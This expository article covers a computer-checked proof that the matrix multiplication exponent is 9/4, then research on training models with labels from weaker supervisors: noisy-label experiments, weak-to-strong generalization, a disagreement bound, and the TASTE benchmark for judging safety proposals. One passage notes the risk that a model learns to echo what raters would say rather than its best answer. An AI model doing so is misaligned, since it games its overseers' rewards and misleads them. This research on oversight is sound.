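Researchers had little evidence for their expectation about the matrix multiplication exponent. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributes their opinions to their sense of how the world should be. They had also watched the best known exponent fall for decades, but a falling upper limit is consistent with any final value below it. Researchers who all extrapolated from that trend would have had no more evidence together than any one of them had alone.

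The evidence seemed to favour the majority shortly before it was proved wrong. In late September OpenAI had reported an exponent below 2.258, and in October it published a method that achieved 9/4. The best known exponent had moved much closer to 2 within weeks, and anyone who expected it to be 2 could have taken this as another step in the right direction. Several mathematicians re-proved the October result in different ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it. One group showed that the argument behind the new method could not give an exponent below 9/4, but a different method might have done so.

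The November proof rules out every other method. If some algorithm beat 9/4, applying it repeatedly could shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another part of the proof shows is possible, so the algorithm can't exist.

Some researchers had doubted the majority view. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. Aaronson was sceptical, having seen no strong argument for 2, but had no strong argument for a higher value either. Aaronson was right that the evidence did not justify the majority's confidence, but was not quite a correct minority on the exponent's value, because "nobody knows" is a different answer from "more than 2". A survey that offered only "2" and "more than 2"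 could not have recorded this view.

The proof is 111 pages long, and few people could check it by reading it. But OpenAI also wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In an independent check on 5 December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). The result of such a check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many experts expected a different answer.

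The Lean statement is slightly narrower than the question mathematicians were asking, because it covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, but not those that also divide. Maier points out that this makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't lower it when the numbers come from an infinite system such as the real numbers.

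## Training a model on labels from people it outperforms

Training labels seldom come with a check as conclusive as a computer-verified proof, and the people who supply them may be less accurate than the model eventually becomes. Researchers call the model the student and whoever supplies its labels the teacher. When the two disagree, the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the student has become more accurate than its teacher.

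### Why a student can beat its teacher

Guan and colleagues, who built a model of each eye doctor in their dataset, also ran a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. They replaced some of the correct labels, each with a different digit chosen at random. Then they trained a small network on 50,000 of these images and tested it on 10,000 others with correct labels.

| Training labels that were wrong | Errors on the test images |
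|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The team changed the labels only once, before training, so each image kept the same label throughout. The errors cancelled out across similar images. When 80% of labels are wrong, about 20% of the fours keep the label "four", while each of the other nine labels appears on only about 8.9% of them. "Four" is therefore the most common label for images that look like a four. This advantage disappears when 90% of labels are wrong, because all ten labels are then equally common among the fours.

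A model needs many more labels to learn from when most of them are wrong. Guan and colleagues calculated how much information each noisy label gives about the true digit, and predicted that 60,000 labels with an 80% error rate would be worth about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave results similar to training on the 60,000 noisy ones.

All of this depends on the errors being random. If a teacher calls 60% of fours "nine" and labels the rest correctly, the most common label for a four is "nine", so the student will learn to call fours "nine". This happens even though the teacher is right about fours 40% of the time, twice as often as the teacher with random errors.

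Experts make both random and systematic errors. A tired ophthalmologist who clicks the wrong grade does little harm to a large training set. But if most ophthalmologists miss microaneurysms that fill a single pixel, the network will learn to grade eyes with such small lesions as healthy.

### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training means training a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study what might happen when people supervise models that know more than they do. A small language model stood in for the people.

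The team first trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. They trained a larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

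If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that matches its teacher scores zero.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the amount varied widely between tasks:

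| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when the teacher was closer in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
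| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training without labels |

The poor result on chatbot responses matters most for AI companies, because they use such predictions to train assistants. (The prediction model is called a reward model.)

The method that worked best on language questions lets the student trust its own answer. In simplified form, training minimises

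$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

where *f* is the student's estimated probability, *w* is the teacher's label, and *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to a definite yes or no. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the target answer. The weight *α* sets how much the student's own answer counts.

This amounts to training the student on a blend of the teacher's answer and its own. Suppose the teacher gives an image a 70% chance of being malignant, but the student leans towards benign. If *α* is one half, the target becomes a 35% chance of malignancy, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly reduced performance for smaller students, whose own answers were presumably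 less reliable. The extra term reinforces the student's existing answers, including its mistakes.

Without it, students copied many of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that a student often agreed with its teacher on more items than the teacher got right, so they must have agreed on some wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

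More training on the same kind of labels can make the problem worse. Unlike random errors, a teacher model's errors depend on the content of each example, so with unlimited data a student should eventually learn to copy them perfectly. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language questions, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

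Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human teachers might pose a harder problem than small language models. Before the experiment, their student models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included good answers to similar questions. If no person knew the answers, a model could not learn them so directly. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors.

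### The disagreement bound

Burns and colleagues noticed that students improved more when they disagreed more with their teachers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions, disagreement guarantees improvement. Their theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number. If *t* is the true answer, *w* the teacher's and *s* the student's, then

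$$\text{mean}(s-t)^2\;\le\;\text{mean}(w-t)^2-\text{mean}(s-w)^2$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two, with all three measured as average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The theorem assumes that the student's possible functions, or ways of turning inputs into answers, form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when developers adjust only the last layer of a network, a common way to adapt a model to a new task. The theorem also assumes that the true function is in the set and that training finds the function in the set closest to the teacher's labels.

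In the proof, the truth, the teacher and the student are the corners of a triangle. Because the set is convex, the student could move in a straight line towards the truth and stay within the set. Training has already brought the student as close to the teacher's labels as the set allows, so the first step along that line can't bring it closer to them. The angle at the student's corner is therefore at least 90 degrees. The opposite side joins the teacher to the truth, and its square is the teacher's error. By Pythagoras's theorem, that square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

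A simple case shows how the error can fall by 0.08. Suppose the true answer is the same for every item, and the student can learn only one number. The number closest to the teacher's labels is their average. If the labels are about 0.35 too high on average, the squared bias is 0.12, and if they also vary randomly with a variance of 0.08, the teacher's total error is 0.20. As with the handwritten digits, averaging removes the random errors but not the systematic one, so the student's error is 0.12.

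A student's disagreement with its teacher stops being a sign of improvement when the student can't represent the truth. Suppose half the items have a true value of 0 and half a true value of 1, and the teacher labels them all correctly. A student that can learn only one number for all the items will predict 0.5. Its mean squared disagreement with the teacher is 0.25, and all of it is the student's error.

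Charikar and colleagues allow for smaller failures of this kind by adding error terms to the bound. One term grows with the square root of *ε*, the error of the best function available to the student. If *ε* is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could cancel an expected improvement of 0.08, depending on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Another term accounts for the limited number of labels, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

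The guarantee also fails if training doesn't find the closest fit to the teacher's labels. A student that learns from too few examples, or relies on a blurred image, can disagree with its teacher for no good reason. The extra term that gives weight to the student's own answers also moves it away from the closest fit, so the theorem doesn't cover the disagreements that term creates. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, though, those disagreements were often improvements.

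The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to models that give only yes-or-no answers. The average of a yes and a no is neither, so these models don't form the convex set that the theorem requires. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the average squared difference between two sets of answers is the share of items on which they differ. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 20% of items and a student disagrees with it on 8%. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as in the theorem, gives an error rate of 12%, but the student would reach that rate only if it were right in every disagreement.

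Later work extends the result to models that output probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a version for cross-entropy, the usual measure when training classifiers. For students whose functions don't form a convex set, they combine the outputs of several models, and the bound gains an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the proof to a closely related measure but still assumes convexity. A student can improve its cross-entropy without becoming more accurate, for example by raising its probability for a correct "yes" from 60% to 90%.

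*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers another explanation for why a student can outperform its teacher, which is that the two have learned different things. It considers a student that is right 60% of the time and reaches 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of items, which would leave plenty of room for the student to improve. If the student were right only on items the teacher also got right, the limit would be the teacher's 70%. A student that starts out very similar to its teacher should therefore gain less.

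Charikar and colleagues' bound also has a practical limit. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the student's improvement over its teacher closely matched the disagreement between the two. They suggest choosing among teachers by subtracting the disagreement from each teacher's error. But measuring that error requires correct labels, which a project lacks when the student knows more than anyone who could check it.

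### More knowledge or more mistakes

The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. For each item, a project has only the raters' label and the model's answer.
2. On some items, the two differ.
3. The record would look the same if the model were right on every disputed item, or if the raters were.
4. The record therefore can't show whether the model knows more than its raters or makes more mistakes.

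For yes-or-no labels, let *d* be the share of items on which the model and the raters disagree, and *r* the share of those disagreements in which the model is right. The model's accuracy minus the raters' is *d*(2*r* − 1). If the raters are right 80% of the time and the model disagrees with them on 8% of items, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 88%, depending on *r*. The project can measure *d* by comparing the two sets of labels, but it can't determine *r* that way.

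Extra assumptions can get around this. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's accuracy from the votes, assuming the raters' errors are independent. But a model trained on the raters' labels has probably learned some of their systematic errors, so its errors aren't independent of theirs, and it may agree with them on a wrong label.

The argument also applies to choosing what to reward. Burns and colleagues discuss the danger that a model will learn to predict what a human rater would say instead of giving its best answer. Such a model, like a rater who copies a model, would get a perfect agreement score and rank above a model that corrected the raters.

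### Judging proposals for safety research

The problem is especially clear in research, where even experts often can't tell in advance which idea will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the paper scored models by how often they chose the same proposal as an experienced researcher.

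A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them worked on each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was highly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

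Claude Fable 5 chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, narrowly better than chance. None of the other models could be distinguished from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the label 77% of the time, based on scores from people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

The 77% measures agreement between researchers, and much of it comes from selecting clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with others outside their pair on only 53% of preferences. Afterwards they agreed on 49%, but on 68% of the preferences they held with strong confidence. Discussion therefore helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions they could defend.

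One could try to estimate accuracy from agreement by assuming that one proposal in each pair really is better, that researchers are equally accurate, and that everyone's errors, including the model's, are independent. Two researchers who agree 77% of the time would then each be right about 87% of the time, and the model, which agrees with researchers 60% of the time, would be right about 64% of the time.

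If researchers share a mistaken view of what works, these figures mean little. In an extreme case, only half of the labels might be right. A model that matched 60% of the labels could then be right on 90% of pairs, by agreeing with all the correct labels and a fifth of the wrong ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the rate of agreement can't rule it out.

Other evidence suggests that some of the models' departures were mistakes. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway, especially when comparing two answers to the same question. Removing the question improved their scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed the models' estimated preference by as much as 25 points, which can't reflect a better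 understanding of the research.

The researchers' labels have weaknesses too. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Another pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not. Baig accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

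Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. A colleague can correct both kinds of mistake. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle. Researchers differed over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality in 21% of the disagreements, so there may have been no correct preference in those cases.

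The lowest-scoring model matched the researcher's preference in about 41% of pairs. A low score from a capable model might mean that it judges research poorly, that it has a bias such as attending too closely to the question, or that it recognises good proposals that researchers undervalue. With 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models may also be due to chance.

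*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that models depart from the research community more often because their ideas are weak than because they have found something others missed. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research published up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. But the reviewers were judging how likely the ideas were to succeed, and they may share the community's blind spots.

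Some research can be scored by its results instead of by experts' opinions. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable failures in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the results don't show that the models were right about the disputed proposals.

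### Evidence that can settle a dispute

A project can learn whether a model is more accurate than its raters by checking a random sample of the items on which they disagree. If the model is right in 60 of 100 sampled disagreements, it is probably right in 50% to 70% of all disagreements. If they disagree on 8% of items, the model would be between zero and about three percentage points more accurate than the raters overall. The estimate applies only to the kinds of items in the sample, and the check has to use evidence that neither the model nor the raters had.

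Later outcomes provide such evidence, as when researchers followed overruled AI flags in breast screening for 39 months. But outcomes take time, may be missing for cases that nobody acted on, and can be expensive to obtain. Baig and colleagues modelled the AI's proposals on human ones designed for one or two researchers over four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that scale, carrying out all 50 proposals in the final test would take at least 200 months of researchers' time and could cost up to $3 million in computing. Even then, a good idea might fail because of a fault in the experiment.

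A proof can settle a dispute almost at once. Most of the effort goes into writing it in a form that a computer can check, though AI has made this much easier. A proof can show that a program meets an exact specification, even if the program is too long for anyone to read, but it can't show that a photograph contains a tumour or that a research idea is important.

Experts can often do better with more time, another scan or a tool such as the filter that revealed new blood vessels in the eye. TASTE's scoring and discussions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per pair in the final test. Longer reviews would catch more misreadings and consider more of the earlier research, but the experts might still share a mistaken expectation.

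If a project already collects several labels for each item, keeping each rater's label takes almost no extra work. The individual labels show whether a model that disagrees with the accepted label also disagrees with all three raters or agrees with one of them, though they can't establish who was right. Guan and colleagues also needed individual labels to model each doctor separately. A project that merges the labels and discards the originals can't recover the dissent or use new evidence to find out which rater was right.

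Some questions can't yet be answered in any of these ways. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives one example, which is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Nobody can observe the outcome until those models exist, and a proof would need an exact description of how they will behave. Experts can spend longer on the question, but their answers will still depend on what they expect future models to be like. A project can at least record each expert's prediction and reasons, along with the model's, to be checked once the smarter models exist.
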